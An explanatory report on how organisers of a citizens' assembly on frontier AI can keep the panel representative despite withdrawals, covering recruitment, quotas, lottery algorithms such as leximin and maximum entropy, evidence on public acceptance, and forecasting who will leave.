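# Keeping a citizens' assembly on frontier AI representative when members withdraw

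## What a citizens' assembly on AI is and why withdrawals matter

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, chosen by lottery (a method called sortition), who learn about a public issue, discuss it at length and recommend what to do about it. Political scientists class it as a type of "mini-public", a term that also covers smaller and shorter events such as citizens' juries and consensus conferences. The American political theorist Robert Dahl proposed the idea in 1970 and later imagined a "minipopulus" of perhaps a thousand people deliberating on one issue for a year. Real mini-publics are much smaller. *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) reports a median of 40 participants in the database kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, with fewer than 78 in three quarters of cases.

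A citizens' assembly's claim to be heard rests mostly on how closely its members resemble the public, since they are not elected like members of parliament and the assembly is not open to everyone like a town meeting. That resemblance can weaken when members withdraw, which here means refusing a seat, failing to appear or leaving early (technical papers say "dropout"), because people who withdraw tend to differ from people who stay. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) examined records from 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada and found higher rates of withdrawal among young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and people with the least education.

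### From invitation to recommendations

In a typical citizens' assembly, organisers send out invitations, often thousands of them, and draw the members by lot from those who volunteer, within limits that keep the group balanced. The members then meet over several days to hear evidence and deliberate, agree on recommendations, and hand them to whoever commissioned the assembly.

An assembly in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia followed this pattern in 2026. It considered how digital technology and AI could help people live independently in old age, including when they are ill or need care. According to *Citizens' assembly on public services with AI*, the organisers invited 5,000 residents aged 16 and over and selected 80 to match the state's population on age, gender, origin, size of home community and highest level of education. The assembly was scheduled to meet for eight days between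 17 April and 23 June, partly in person and partly online. The state parliament promised to debate the recommendations and pass them to the relevant committee.

Other assemblies on AI have also represented a regional or local public. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes how 40 residents of Snohomish County, in Washington State, considered how their county government should use AI. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) records an assembly in November 2025 at which 40 citizens of French-speaking Switzerland drew up proposals on AI.

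National assemblies on AI have been slower to arrive. Ireland has used citizens' assemblies on several constitutional questions, and a parliamentary committee on AI there called for one on AI in its first interim report, which the public broadcaster RTÉ covered in December 2025. The committee repeated the call in June 2026, according to *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a statement from Fine Gael, the party of the committee's vice chair, James Geoghegan. Geoghegan was still proposing an assembly in November, The Irish Times reported in *Fine Gael considers ‘AI dividend tax credit’ for businesses* (2026). The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* presents the case for a standing British assembly on AI and society.

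Most of these bodies deal with what a government should do with AI or with AI's domestic effects. How fast companies should develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, is a much larger question, and so far it has led to more proposals than panels. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) calls for a global citizens' assembly on it. A month earlier, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposed reaching such an assembly in three stages: a fast worldwide consultation through AI models, then online deliberation between people, then local and national assemblies that feed into a final global one. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI seeks a place for community assemblies and global citizen deliberation in international AI governance. AI companies have also run public consultations. In 2023, for instance, Anthropic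 gathered principles for a model from about 1,000 Americans.

A county that convenes a panel on its own software can adopt the advice itself, and the panel should mirror the county's residents. For a panel on the pace of frontier AI development, it is less clear which public the members should represent, no single government can carry out the advice everywhere, and a few companies have a very large stake in what the panel decides.

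### Pool, panel, quota and alternate

The *pool* is the people who received an invitation and volunteered. The *panel* is the people drawn from the pool to serve. A *quota* is the minimum and maximum number of panel members from a given group. An *alternate* is a person chosen in advance to replace a member who withdraws.

Assos and colleagues illustrate quotas with a panel of 100 for Wisconsin. The panel must contain 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters. It must also contain 30 to 36 people with a college degree and 64 to 70 without. Suppose the draw meets every quota, with 42 Democrats, 41 Republicans and 17 undecided voters, of whom 34 have degrees and 66 do not. If three Republicans and two undecided voters then withdraw, all without degrees, the panel is left with 38 Republicans and 61 people without degrees, both below the lower limits.

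Two Republican alternates with degrees would restore the party balance but not the education quota. Two Republicans without degrees, plus one more person without a degree from any of the three camps, would bring both numbers back within their limits. The organisers need either Republicans without degrees or enough alternates to supply the two traits separately. Five vacancies leave little room for the second option, and the organisers must choose the alternates before they know who will withdraw.

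### When members withdraw, and what organisers can still repair

Withdrawals begin after the draw. People who ignore the invitation never enter the pool, so they do not count as withdrawals, although their absence affects the later stages.

Some people refuse a seat when the organisers offer it, or give it up in the following weeks. These withdrawals are the easiest to fix, because the organisers can still search the rest of the pool for someone with a similar combination of traits. Months often pass between the draw and the opening session, and with enough time the organisers can also send new invitations to groups that are scarce in the pool. Replacement from the pool fails when it holds few people like those who left, or when the possible replacements have made other plans.

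Other members do not appear on the first day, or cancel just before it. At the G1000, a large Belgian mini-public, only 70% of the people selected came. Assos and colleagues point out that by then it is too late to recruit for a process lasting several days, so the organisers have only the alternates they already have. Some organisations draw an entire duplicate panel and pay its members to attend the opening day; others seat extra people from groups they expect to shrink. Both precautions cost money. A duplicate panel is drawn in the same way as the first, so it does not adjust for the groups that withdraw most. Seating extra people relies on the organisers' guess about who will be missing.

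A withdrawal partway through the assembly is even harder to handle. An alternate can restore the numbers but will have missed the evidence and early discussions, and the member who left may already have influenced the others. Some of this damage is avoidable if the alternate has followed the sessions from the start. When a member leaves near the final vote, organisers can often change only the voting rules and the public account of who took part.

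### What "representative" can mean for 40 or 100 people

Organisers usually call a panel representative when it resembles the population on a list of traits, such as age, gender, education and region. Quotas can achieve this quite exactly for each listed trait, but not for every combination of traits. Spada and Peixoto give an example with four traits of five equal groups each, plus gender with two. A panel would need 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 1,250 people to include even one person from every combination. Quotas also don't correct imbalances in traits that organisers leave off the list. Luxembourg's 2022 climate assembly matched the country's balance of nationals and non-nationals, yet 43% of its members found politics very interesting, against 24% of the population.

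Opinions are harder to match than demographic traits, because a small group's opinions can differ widely from the population's by chance alone. If a share *p* of the population holds a view, the margin of error for a simple random sample of *n* people, at 95% confidence, is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 60% support and 40 people, the margin is 15 percentage points, so support on the panel could easily lie between 45% and 75%. With 100 people it is still nearly 10 points. The formula also assumes that everyone drawn takes part, but Spada and Peixoto found a median acceptance rate of 4% among the cases that reported one. If people with particular opinions are more willing to volunteer, a larger panel does not remove the bias.

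"Representative" can also refer to the fairness of the lottery, meaning that everyone has a roughly equal chance of a seat. The *Frequently asked questions* of a website on AI and democracy describe sortition this way. Equal chances and quotas conflict. Suppose organisers send 20,000 invitations, 6,600 to graduates and 13,400 to people without degrees, and that 700 graduates and 300 others volunteer. An equal lottery among these volunteers would seat about 70 graduates on a panel of 100. To seat 34 graduates instead, the organisers must give each graduate in the pool a *selection probability*, the chance of being drawn, of about 5%, and each non-graduate one of 22%.

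That looks unfair to the graduates who volunteered. But counted from the invitation, both groups had a chance of about 1 in 200, so the quota corrected an inequality that volunteering introduced. Choosing between the two calculations is a matter of judgement. Quotas also create a practical problem, because volunteers with rare combinations of traits get much better odds. Spada and Peixoto warn that people who know the criteria could exploit this. Better selection algorithms reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

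Many scholars of deliberation care less about proportions than about whether the relevant viewpoints are included. A good discussion needs someone to make each serious argument, but that person's camp may not need its exact share of seats. Matching the population's proportions does not guarantee that small minorities' views are included. A view held by 2% of the population has only a 55% chance of appearing in a random group of 40, and an 87% chance in a group of 100. Organisers can reserve seats for such views, but three reserved seats out of 40 would give a 2% minority 7.5% of the votes. Organisers would also have to decide which viewpoints are relevant, and the parties to a dispute over AI would probably contest their decision.

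Spada and Peixoto distinguish *input representativeness*, how well members' initial preferences match the population's, from *output representativeness*, how closely the panel's decision matches what the population would decide after the same process. Members influence each other when they talk, so one panel's conclusion may depend heavily on who happened to speak well. Estimating the public's considered judgement would therefore take several independent panels. Spada and Peixoto want advocates to stop justifying assemblies by their representativeness and to rely on more specific merits, such as including people whom existing institutions exclude. This reasonably corrects some inflated claims, but it doesn't make withdrawals less important, because the people whom existing institutions exclude are often the most likely to withdraw.

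### How composition affects public acceptance

In late 2022, 1,308 adults in Ireland took part in a survey experiment whose hypotheses and analysis plan the researcher had filed in advance. They read about an imaginary decision on a universal basic income of €200 a week. In one version parliament decided alone, and in another it first consulted a mini-public that closely mirrored the population. In the other four, the mini-public overrepresented either university graduates or people who disagreed with the respondent about the policy, by 5 or 20 percentage points. The researcher always had the decision go against the respondent's view, because people seldom question a procedure that gives them what they want.

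Compared with parliament alone, the representative mini-public raised ratings of both fairness and willingness to accept the decision by 0.17, or about 60% of a standard deviation. When graduates were overrepresented by 5 points, the gain in fairness fell to 0.09 and the gain in acceptance to 0.05. When opponents were overrepresented by 5 points, both gains were roughly half the original. With a 20-point surplus of opponents, both estimates were −0.01, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A 20-point surplus of graduates also seemed to do more harm than a 5-point surplus, but that difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that a large bias removes the benefit is therefore firm for opinions but weaker for education.

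Five percentage points is only two people on a panel of 40. If two non-graduates leave and two graduates replace them, the graduate share rises by that much.

A survey experiment on Luxembourg's climate assembly, which had 60 members and 40 substitutes, gave a less alarming result. Midway through the assembly's work, the researchers randomly divided 2,250 respondents into seven groups. One group received no information about the members, and each of the others learned one true fact about the assembly's composition, for example that people with at most upper secondary education made up 36% of the assembly and 46% of the population, or that the share of nationals was 53% in both. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 10, how likely they were to accept the recommendations of an assembly like this one. None of the six facts made a statistically significant difference across the whole sample.

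The effects appeared when the researchers split respondents by their earlier attitudes. Among people who had not been willing to accept such an assembly's results, learning that its balance of nationals was accurate raised the average from 5.9 to 6.4. People who had been willing became less so when they learned that the less educated were under-represented, or that supporters of the government or of climate action were over-represented. Among highly educated respondents, learning of the shortage of less educated members lowered the average by almost a full point. The researchers tested six facts in several subgroups, so a few differences like these could arise by chance.

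The Irish respondents had just lost a decision and were comparing procedures, while the Luxembourg respondents were judging recommendations not yet written, from a real assembly that most had already heard of. Composition seems likely to matter most to people who dislike the outcome and have reason to look for a flaw. Ordinary citizens may never hear that a panel was skewed, but on a contested AI policy the losing side has an incentive to tell them. Neither experiment tested how people react to withdrawals themselves, or whether explaining them openly helps.

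### Two assumptions about the people involved

Methods for keeping a panel balanced usually assume that conditions outside the panel are fixed. Assos and colleagues start from a known pool of people with known traits and treat each withdrawal as independent of the others. They have in mind withdrawals caused by illness, a late work commitment, or childcare that falls through.

This leaves two assumptions to test for an assembly on frontier AI. One is that the pool of available volunteers stays fixed, whatever the subject, the rules or the membership of the panel. The other is that nobody in the pool volunteers, stays or leaves in order to change the result. Both may be close enough to the truth for an assembly on technology in elderly care. But when the question is whether a handful of companies must slow down, an employer could encourage its staff to volunteer, and members who expect to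 lose could walk out together before the vote.

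## Recruiting volunteers and drawing the panel

The organisers create the pool of volunteers through their choice of population, address list and quotas, although selection methods take the pool as given. These choices determine who can sit on the panel and who is available to replace a member who withdraws.

### Who can receive an invitation

A panel can mirror a population only if its organisers can define that population and contact its members. The Swiss assembly on AI covered people aged 16 and over in French-speaking Switzerland. The Belgian foreign ministry held a panel on AI in 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the Council of the European Union. According to its report, published by the participation consultancy Missions Publiques, the panel also invited people aged 16 and over but excluded holders of political office, political party employees, serving diplomats and members of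 the organising bodies. An assembly on frontier AI would also need a rule about people who work for AI companies.

The Nordic countries have central population registers, which make it easy to give everyone the same chance of receiving an invitation. Organisers in the United Kingdom and the United States use postal lists of households instead. In *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies*, Gölz, Maly and colleagues (2025) point out that these lists under-represent rural areas, Hispanic households and households that do not speak English, among others.

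In Germany each municipality keeps its own register, and organisers must ask each one for access. The organisers of a national assembly on nutrition wanted to send 20,000 letters through at most 80 municipalities while giving every resident an equal chance of receiving one. A town with 0.1% of the population should receive 20 letters on average, so if the lottery picks it only one time in ten, it must receive 200 letters when picked. But many small towns are reluctant to let organisers write to more than about a tenth of their residents. Gölz and colleagues devised algorithms that keep the chances equal within such limits.

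Organisers can also send more invitations to groups they expect to be short of. The Belgian panel sent half of its 16,200 invitations to people in less favourable socioeconomic circumstances and a third to people aged 16 to 24. According to the report, 1,170 people volunteered, a response rate of 7.2%. (The website of the ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, lists 1,070, but the reported rate fits the higher number.) Even so, 28 of the 60 members (47%) had some higher education, against a target of 41%, and only ten (17%) had no more than lower secondary schooling, against a target of 22%.

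Sending extra letters to a group that rarely volunteers is still worth the cost, because it leaves less imbalance for the draw to correct and more people in the pool who could replace a member from that group.

### Whether to set quotas on views, use or exposure to AI

Age, gender, education and region are easy to set quotas for, because official statistics show each group's share of the population. An assembly on AI could also set quotas for what people already think of AI, whether they use it, and how much it could change their work.

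The best evidence on whether to include prior views comes from climate policy. In two surveys, with 1,151 and 576 respondents, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (*Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, 2026) showed people in the United Kingdom pairs of imaginary assembly members and asked which would represent them better. For a general-purpose assembly, a difference in party put respondents off a candidate more than any other difference. For a climate assembly, concern about climate change mattered most when the profiles left party out. When the profiles showed both, party came first and climate concern second, ahead of age, region, gender, education and every other demographic trait.

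In the researchers' simulation, quotas on demographics and party did little to balance panels on climate concern. They treated the 1,151 respondents as a pool and drew 250 panels of 40 under each of several rules. They then measured the share of seats that would have to move from one level of concern to another for the panel to match the pool. With no quotas, the average was 9.4%, or nearly four seats. With quotas on seven demographic traits it was 9.5%, and adding party lowered it only to 9.1%. A quota on climate concern itself cut it to 3.5%, between one and two seats.

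This result probably carries over to AI, where views may follow party less closely than views on climate do. Kalayci and colleagues compared each panel with its own pool, so their experiment measured only errors from chance and left out the larger danger of a skewed pool. People who are excited or alarmed by AI may volunteer more readily than people who seldom think about it, which would push every panel in the same direction. On the other hand, respondents chose individuals to represent them, and the study did not test whether a quota on views makes people trust a whole panel more.

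A quota on views can be hard to fill, as Climate Assembly UK found in 2020. Its organisers invited 30,000 households, with about 60,000 eligible people, and 1,715 volunteered for 110 seats. Based on their share of the population, people who were not at all concerned about climate change should have had 6.5 seats, but Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, found only four of them in the pool. That share implies that about 3,500 of them lived in the invited households, so roughly one in 900 volunteered, compared with one in 35 overall. At that rate, the organisers would have had to reach more than 100,000 people to expect even seven such volunteers, and seating all seven would have left nobody in reserve.

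Each added trait also makes it harder to replace a member with someone similar. The Swiss assembly had 177 volunteers. Four age groups, two sexes, three levels of education and three political positions make 72 combinations, an average of two or three volunteers each. Adding attitude to AI, with three categories, makes 216 combinations, more than there are volunteers. Quotas do not require a member from every combination, but a departing member's closest match in the pool will usually differ in some trait.

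There are also no official figures for the share of the population that holds each view, so to set quotas the organisers would have to commission a separate survey of the public in which taking part does not depend on interest in AI. Nobody can check a declared opinion the way an identity document confirms a volunteer's age, so people who want a seat can claim to hold whichever view is scarce.

Use of AI is easier to ask about, but a quota on it would achieve less. In the Swiss survey, 87% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in the past year, so a quota would mainly reserve about five of 40 seats for people who had used none. It would not distinguish someone who occasionally uses AI to translate a letter from someone who works with it all day.

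How exposed people's jobs are to AI matters more to the policy questions, but their own estimates partly reflect their opinions about AI. About 34% of the Swiss respondents thought AI was likely to replace or deeply transform their job within five years, and 39% thought it unlikely. Occupation is a steadier measure, and organisers can compare it with labour statistics. FPS Foreign Affairs lists profession among the selection criteria for the Belgian panel, although the panel's own report does not list it.

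For a panel on frontier AI, the most useful addition is probably one quota on prior views, with two or three broad answers and generous limits. The question should concern AI in general, because a quota on the policy under discussion would nearly fix the first vote in advance and give volunteers more reason to misstate their position. Organisers can also record AI use and occupation without setting quotas on them. This adds one or two lines to a form and lets anyone check later whether the panel was unbalanced.

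### From 7,000 letters to 40 members in Switzerland

The Swiss organisers combined recruitment with a survey. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 randomly selected addresses, balanced by age and sex. Each person received a letter with a short questionnaire about AI and a question about whether they would attend all four days of an assembly. The EPFL AI Center received 734 responses, and 177 respondents volunteered, about 2.5% of those invited. The questionnaire recorded education and political position, so the group's composition can be tracked at each step.

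| Stage | People | Tertiary education | Political left (0–3) | Centre (4–7) | Right (8–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 734 | 44.0% | 25.8% | 63.0% | 11.2% |
| Volunteers | 177 | 49.2% | 27.3% | 65.8% | 6.8% |
| Members | 40 | 37.5% | 29.7% | 62.2% | 8.1% |

The political shares leave out people who did not state a position: 71 respondents, 16 volunteers and three members.

People with tertiary education were more willing to volunteer, but the draw selected them at a lower rate. They made up about 87 of the 177 volunteers but only 15 of the 40 members. About 17% of them ended up on the panel, compared with 28% of the other volunteers. Their share of the panel was even lower than their share of respondents. That is reasonable if educated people were more likely to answer a questionnaire about AI, since the organisers based their targets partly on population statistics.

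The political right lost more of its share at the volunteering step, and the draw restored less of it. Of the respondents who stated a position, about 15% of those on the right volunteered, compared with 25% of everyone else. That left 11 people on the right in the pool, three of whom became members. The left's share rose at both steps. These numbers are very small, though. Replacing one other member with someone from the right would have raised the right's share to 10.8%, almost exactly its share among respondents.

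The organisers set targets for age, sex, education and political position, then weighted each volunteer's chance of being drawn to meet all the targets as closely as possible. This weighting makes a balanced panel likely but, unlike quotas with fixed limits, does not guarantee one.

When someone refused a seat or turned out to be unavailable, the organisers drew another volunteer at random on the same principle, until they had 40 members. The final panel was still unbalanced in places, with eight members from the small canton of Jura and only three from Neuchâtel. The EPFL AI Center attributes this to chance and to a few refusals and replacements. Its report does not give the number of refusals or the composition of the first 40 people drawn, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the imbalance came from the lottery and how much from withdrawals.

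The organisers also knew every volunteer's view of AI from the same questionnaire. Among respondents, 37% felt positive about its effect on society, 30% neutral and 31% negative. The draw had no target for these views, and the final report gives the shares for respondents only. If enthusiasts or sceptics were more willing to give up two weekends, they may have been overrepresented on the panel. Respondents may not have been representative of the public either, since the EPFL AI Center suspects that the technical subject discouraged people who felt unfamiliar with AI.

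### Why volunteers cannot all have the same chance

Consider an invented panel of 40 people on frontier AI. Its quotas require 24 members without a degree and 16 with one, and 20 members under 45 and 20 who are older. The organisers have not recorded anyone's views on AI. They sent 12,000 letters to a random sample of the public and received 240 volunteers:

- 20 people under 45 without a degree
- 60 older people without a degree
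- 60 people under 45 with a degree
- 100 older people with a degree

An equal lottery would give everyone a one-in-six chance of being selected, but it would reproduce the pool's skew. On average, it would seat about 13 people without a degree instead of 24, and about 13 people under 45 instead of 20.

Under the quotas, the 80 volunteers without a degree have an average 30% chance of being selected, while the 160 graduates average 10%. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) points out that no algorithm can avoid such a gap when the pool is skewed.

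The quotas still leave some freedom in how the chances of selection are divided within each group. If the panel includes *x* of the 20 young people without degrees, it must also include 24 − *x* older people without degrees, 20 − *x* young graduates and *x* − 4 older graduates. Any whole number *x* from 4 to 20 satisfies the quotas. The methods below differ in how they use that freedom.

| Volunteers | Number in pool | Equal lottery (breaks quotas) | Correction for willingness | Leximin | Maximum entropy |
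|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45, no degree | 20 | 17% | 60% | 70% | 50% |
| 45 or over, no degree | 60 | 17% | 20% | 17% | 23% |
| Under 45, degree | 60 | 17% | 13% | 10% | 17% |
| 45 or over, degree | 100 | 17% | 8% | 10% | 6% |

### Correcting for unequal willingness

One approach aims to give everyone who might receive a letter an equal chance of selection, rather than just everyone who volunteered. If volunteer *i* belongs to a group that accepts invitations with probability *q*ᵢ, the lottery should give that person a weight of 1/*q*ᵢ. For a panel of *k* people, that person's selection probability is *k*/*q*ᵢ divided by the sum of all volunteers' weights.

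In the invented case, suppose half of the people with degrees and half of those without are under 45. The 12,000 letters then reached 3,600 people under 45 without degrees, of whom 20 volunteered, or one in 180. They also reached 2,400 graduates aged 45 or over, of whom 100 volunteered, or one in 24. The weights are 180 and 24, and the selection probabilities are 60% and 8%. Multiplying each group's volunteering rate by its selection probability gives both groups the same overall chance of a seat, one in 300.

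Estimating *q*ᵢ is hard because organisers usually learn nothing about the people who ignore their letters. Flanigan and colleagues (2020) estimated it for Climate Assembly UK by comparing the pool with a general survey of the population. They assumed that each trait can independently give someone a reason to decline. Their estimates suggested that highly educated, older, urban, male and non-white people were more willing to take part, and that the least willing person in the pool had a 0.78% probability of accepting.

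The researchers then simulated the whole process on an artificial population of 60 million. Their method gave people nearly equal chances of reaching the panel. The selection software used at the time by the Sortition Foundation, a British non-profit, gave some people less than half an equal chance and others 1.3 times an equal chance.

The correction accounts only for the traits included in it. If interest in AI drives people to volunteer, an estimate based on age, education and region will miss that. The Swiss questionnaire offers a partial remedy, because it recorded the views of 557 people who answered but did not volunteer. Organisers of a future assembly could use such answers to estimate how willingness to volunteer varies with attitudes to AI, though they still wouldn't know the views of people who never answered.

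### Raising the lowest chances first

The leximin rule uses only the pool of volunteers, regardless of who was invited. Of all the lotteries that always produce a panel within the quotas, it selects the one that makes the lowest selection probability of any volunteer as high as possible. If several lotteries tie, it maximizes the second-lowest probability, then the third-lowest, and so on.

In the invented pool, graduates have the lowest chances of selection. Seating more young people without degrees raises the chances of older graduates and lowers those of young graduates. When *x* is 14, both groups of graduates have a 10% chance, and any other choice would leave one of them with less. But this choice also gives young people without degrees a 70% chance. Counted from the invitation, the chances are one in 240 for older graduates and one in 400 for younger ones.

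Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues developed the leximin rule in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (2021) because existing software gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection. The older software added members one by one and passed over anyone who seemed likely to break a quota later. In one real pool of 404 people for a panel of 40, an equal lottery would have given everyone a 9.9% chance. The older software gave at least one person a chance of 0.11% or less, while leximin gave everyone at least 4.7%. Across ten real pools, the lowest chance under leximin ranged from 26% to 65% of an equal chance. Under the older software, the lowest chance was close to zero in nine of the ten pools, mostly for people with several traits that were already common in the pool.

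There are far too many possible panels to list, so the software builds a short list step by step. It begins with a few panels that meet the quotas and finds the fairest way to divide the probability among them. It then searches for the new panel that would most improve fairness, adds it and recalculates. When no new panel would help, the lottery is optimal, and the software draws one panel from the list.

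A short list also lets organisers hold the lottery in public. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers numbered 1,000 panels from 000 to 999 and drew three digits from lottery machines. Every volunteer could see beforehand how many of the panels included them.

The rule has since become common. Organisers used Panelot, a free website that offers leximin and related methods, to draw 1,071 assemblies in 2024 and 2025 (Flanigan and Volić, 2026, in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*).

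### Making every valid panel equally likely

Two lotteries can give each volunteer the same chance of selection but allow different combinations of people. Suppose four volunteers, A, B, C and D, compete for two seats. One lottery tosses a coin to choose between the pair A and B and the pair C and D. Another chooses at random among all six possible pairs. Everyone has a 50% chance in both, but in the coin toss A can never sit with C. Leximin can restrict combinations in a similar way because it draws from a short list of panels.

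Maximum-entropy selection avoids this. If *D*(*P*) is the probability that the lottery produces panel *P*, the entropy of the lottery is −Σ *D*(*P*) log *D*(*P*), summed over all panels that meet the quotas. Entropy measures how unpredictable the result is, and it is highest when every valid panel is equally likely.

de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, describe an equivalent procedure that needs no mathematics. Draw 40 names from a hat, check whether they meet the quotas, and put them all back if they do not. Repeat until a group passes. Done literally, this would take far too long, so their software reaches the same result by counting the valid panels. If education were the only trait with a quota, and the quota set exact numbers, the method would amount to ordinary stratified sampling: draw 24 people at random from those without degrees and 16 from the graduates.

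When both quotas apply to the invented pool, the method gives young people without degrees about a 50% chance of selection and older graduates about a 6% chance. Older graduates have a low chance because few valid panels have room for many of them. Some volunteers in real pools also have low chances. Across 47 such pools, the least likely volunteer's chance of selection had a median of 0.8% under maximum entropy and 5.2% under leximin.

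The maximum-entropy lottery does better than leximin on traits that have no quota. De Azevedo and Gölz repeatedly removed one quota from a real case, drew panels without it, and checked how often the panels met it anyway. Maximum-entropy panels did so more often. In many cases, no panel on leximin's short list met the missing quota, so the chance of meeting it was zero. This is a reason for an assembly that has not recorded volunteers' views on AI to prefer the maximum-entropy lottery.

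The method can fail when there are many quotas. It produced a panel for 78 of 86 real pools, and all eight failures had quotas on at least eight traits. A panel with quotas on age, gender, education, region and party would reach eight if its organisers added views on AI, use of AI and exposure to it at work. A public lottery also needs a longer list of possible panels. With 1,000 volunteers, a list of 10,000 panels would almost certainly keep each person's chance of selection within 2.5 percentage points of its target.

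A hybrid method takes the selection probabilities from leximin and then makes the lottery as random as those probabilities allow. It keeps nearly all the variety of pure maximum entropy and, given enough computing time, leximin's protection for the people with the lowest chances. Where it works, it looks like the best choice for a contested subject such as AI, but the software could complete it for only 48 of the 86 pools. Organisers who have to use one of the simpler methods should announce which one before they see the pool, so that nobody can accuse them of choosing a lottery to get the result they want.

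The choice of selection method also affects how many replacements remain. In the invented pool, leximin seats an average of 14 of the 20 young people without degrees and leaves six, while maximum entropy seats about ten and leaves ten. Young people and people without degrees withdraw more often, so a leximin panel has more members who are likely to leave and, unless the organisers have reserved alternates, fewer similar people to replace them.

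If one view is overrepresented among the volunteers and nobody has measured this, no lottery can correct it. Suppose that 60% of the 240 volunteers want AI development to go faster, compared with 40% of the public, and that the split is the same in all four groups. Every method in the table would then meet the age and education quotas exactly but seat 24 supporters of faster development on average, compared with 16 on a panel that mirrored the public.

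## Forecasting who will withdraw and reducing the number who do

A panel that meets every quota when it is drawn may no longer do so by the opening day. How far it departs from the quotas depends on how much withdrawal rates differ between groups, which organisers can estimate roughly from past assemblies.

### Who has left past assemblies

Assos and colleagues found that much the same groups withdrew most in the three American assemblies as in the 22 Canadian ones, although a different organisation ran the assemblies in each country. These groups included young people, minorities, people in less permanent housing and the least educated. The researchers suspect that mishaps such as illness can happen to anyone, but that people with less money and support find them harder to overcome. That is plausible, but the records show only whether a member left, not the reason.

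The comparison also takes one trait at a time. Young people are more likely to rent, so a high withdrawal rate among renters may partly reflect their age, or a high rate among young people may partly reflect the fact that many of them rent.

The US rates cover only people who accepted a seat and later gave it up. In two of the three assemblies, a fairly large number of people declined or did not reply when the organisers told them they had a place. The researchers excluded these people from their estimates, because faults in the recruitment process might have been to blame, and counted their replacements as members. Organisers therefore need a separate allowance for refusals in the first days after the draw.

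A Finnish experiment in 2012 recorded people's views on the topic under discussion, which the North American records lack. Researchers started with 12,000 people and ended with 207, who spent a weekend at Åbo Akademi University discussing immigration. Age and life situation were the main predictors of who dropped out along the way. But people with negative views of immigration were also more likely to drop out, and so were people who said they avoided the company of those with different opinions. As a result, opposition to immigration was slightly under-represented in the discussions.

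Most of the fall from 12,000 to 207 came before anyone had a seat, so the Finnish results combine reluctance to volunteer with withdrawal as defined here. They also differ from the North American results on age. In Finland, people in early middle age were the most likely to drop out, probably because they had the least free time. Assos and colleagues grouped everyone aged 35 to 64 together in the US data, which could hide a similar peak among parents of young children.

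### From past withdrawals to a forecast

To turn such patterns into a forecast, organisers need a withdrawal probability for each member of the new panel. Assos and colleagues calculate it by multiplying a baseline by one factor for each of the member's recorded traits:

*ρ*ᵢ = *β*₀ × *β*(age of *i*) × *β*(education of *i*) × …

Here *ρ*ᵢ is the probability that member *i* withdraws, *β*₀ is the baseline, and each other *β* is the factor for one of the member's categories.

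The invented panel of 40 from the previous section has 24 members without a degree and 16 with one. In this example, half of each group is under 45, and the baseline is 30%. The age factor is 1 for people under 45 and ⅔ for people aged 45 or over. The education factor is 1 for people without a degree and 0.4 for graduates.

| Members | Number on panel | Calculation | Withdrawal probability | Expected withdrawals |
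|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45, no degree | 12 | 30% × 1 × 1 | 30% | 3.6 |
| 45 or over, no degree | 12 | 30% × ⅔ × 1 | 20% | 2.4 |
| Under 45, degree | 8 | 30% × 1 × 0.4 | 12% | 1.0 |
| 45 or over, degree | 8 | 30% × ⅔ × 0.4 | 8% | 0.6 |

On average, 25% of the 24 members without a degree and 10% of the 16 graduates will leave, so the organisers should expect to lose six members without a degree and one or two graduates. The share of members without a degree then falls only from 60% to about 56%, but the panel is six people short of its quota for that group.

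The organisers do not know the baseline or the factors and must estimate them from past assemblies. The usual method, which Assos and colleagues also use, is maximum likelihood. Any proposed set of values gives each past member a probability of leaving. The probability of what actually happened is that number for a member who left, and one minus that number for a member who stayed. Multiplying these probabilities over all past members gives the likelihood of the whole record, and the software searches for the values that maximise it.

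With a single trait, the estimate for each group is the share of its past members who withdrew. If 50 of 200 past members without a degree withdrew, the estimate is 25%. With several traits, the software finds the values that best fit all the groups at once. It can then separate the effect of age from that of housing if the records include enough older renters and enough young homeowners.

Multiplying the effects of traits is a strong assumption. In the example, being under 45 raises the probability by half for graduates and non-graduates alike, even if being young actually matters only for people in insecure jobs. Flanigan and colleagues first used this formula to estimate who would volunteer. It was clearly justified there, because a person volunteers only if none of their traits gives them a reason to decline, and the probabilities of independent events multiply. The reasoning fits withdrawal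 less well because one good reason is enough to make someone leave, so multiplying the probabilities of staying would be more natural. Assos and colleagues chose the formula because it had worked for volunteering, and they note that their algorithm for selecting alternates works with any other method of prediction.

### How the forecasts compared with what happened

Assos and colleagues tested the forecasts on the three US assemblies. For each assembly, they fitted the model to the other two, added up the predicted withdrawals in each group, and compared the totals with the number who actually left. A forecast is *well calibrated* if the predicted and actual numbers agree.

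The forecast was fairly well calibrated for the second assembly and far off for the first and third. The third was an odd case because only one person withdrew. That also weakens the other two tests, because the forecasts for the first and second assemblies each drew almost all their information about withdrawals from the other assembly. Only one of those two forecasts worked, so its success may have been partly luck.

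The model also had many values to estimate from little data. The US records share five traits (gender, age, housing, education and race or ethnicity), with 19 categories in all. The model needed a separate factor for each category, and some categories probably contained only a few people who left.

Even a perfect forecast would often differ noticeably from the number of withdrawals in a single assembly. On the invented panel, the expected number is 7.6, but if members leave independently, anything from three to twelve would be unremarkable. Losing four or eleven people would therefore not show that the organisers' estimates were wrong. They can judge the estimates only by pooling results from several assemblies.

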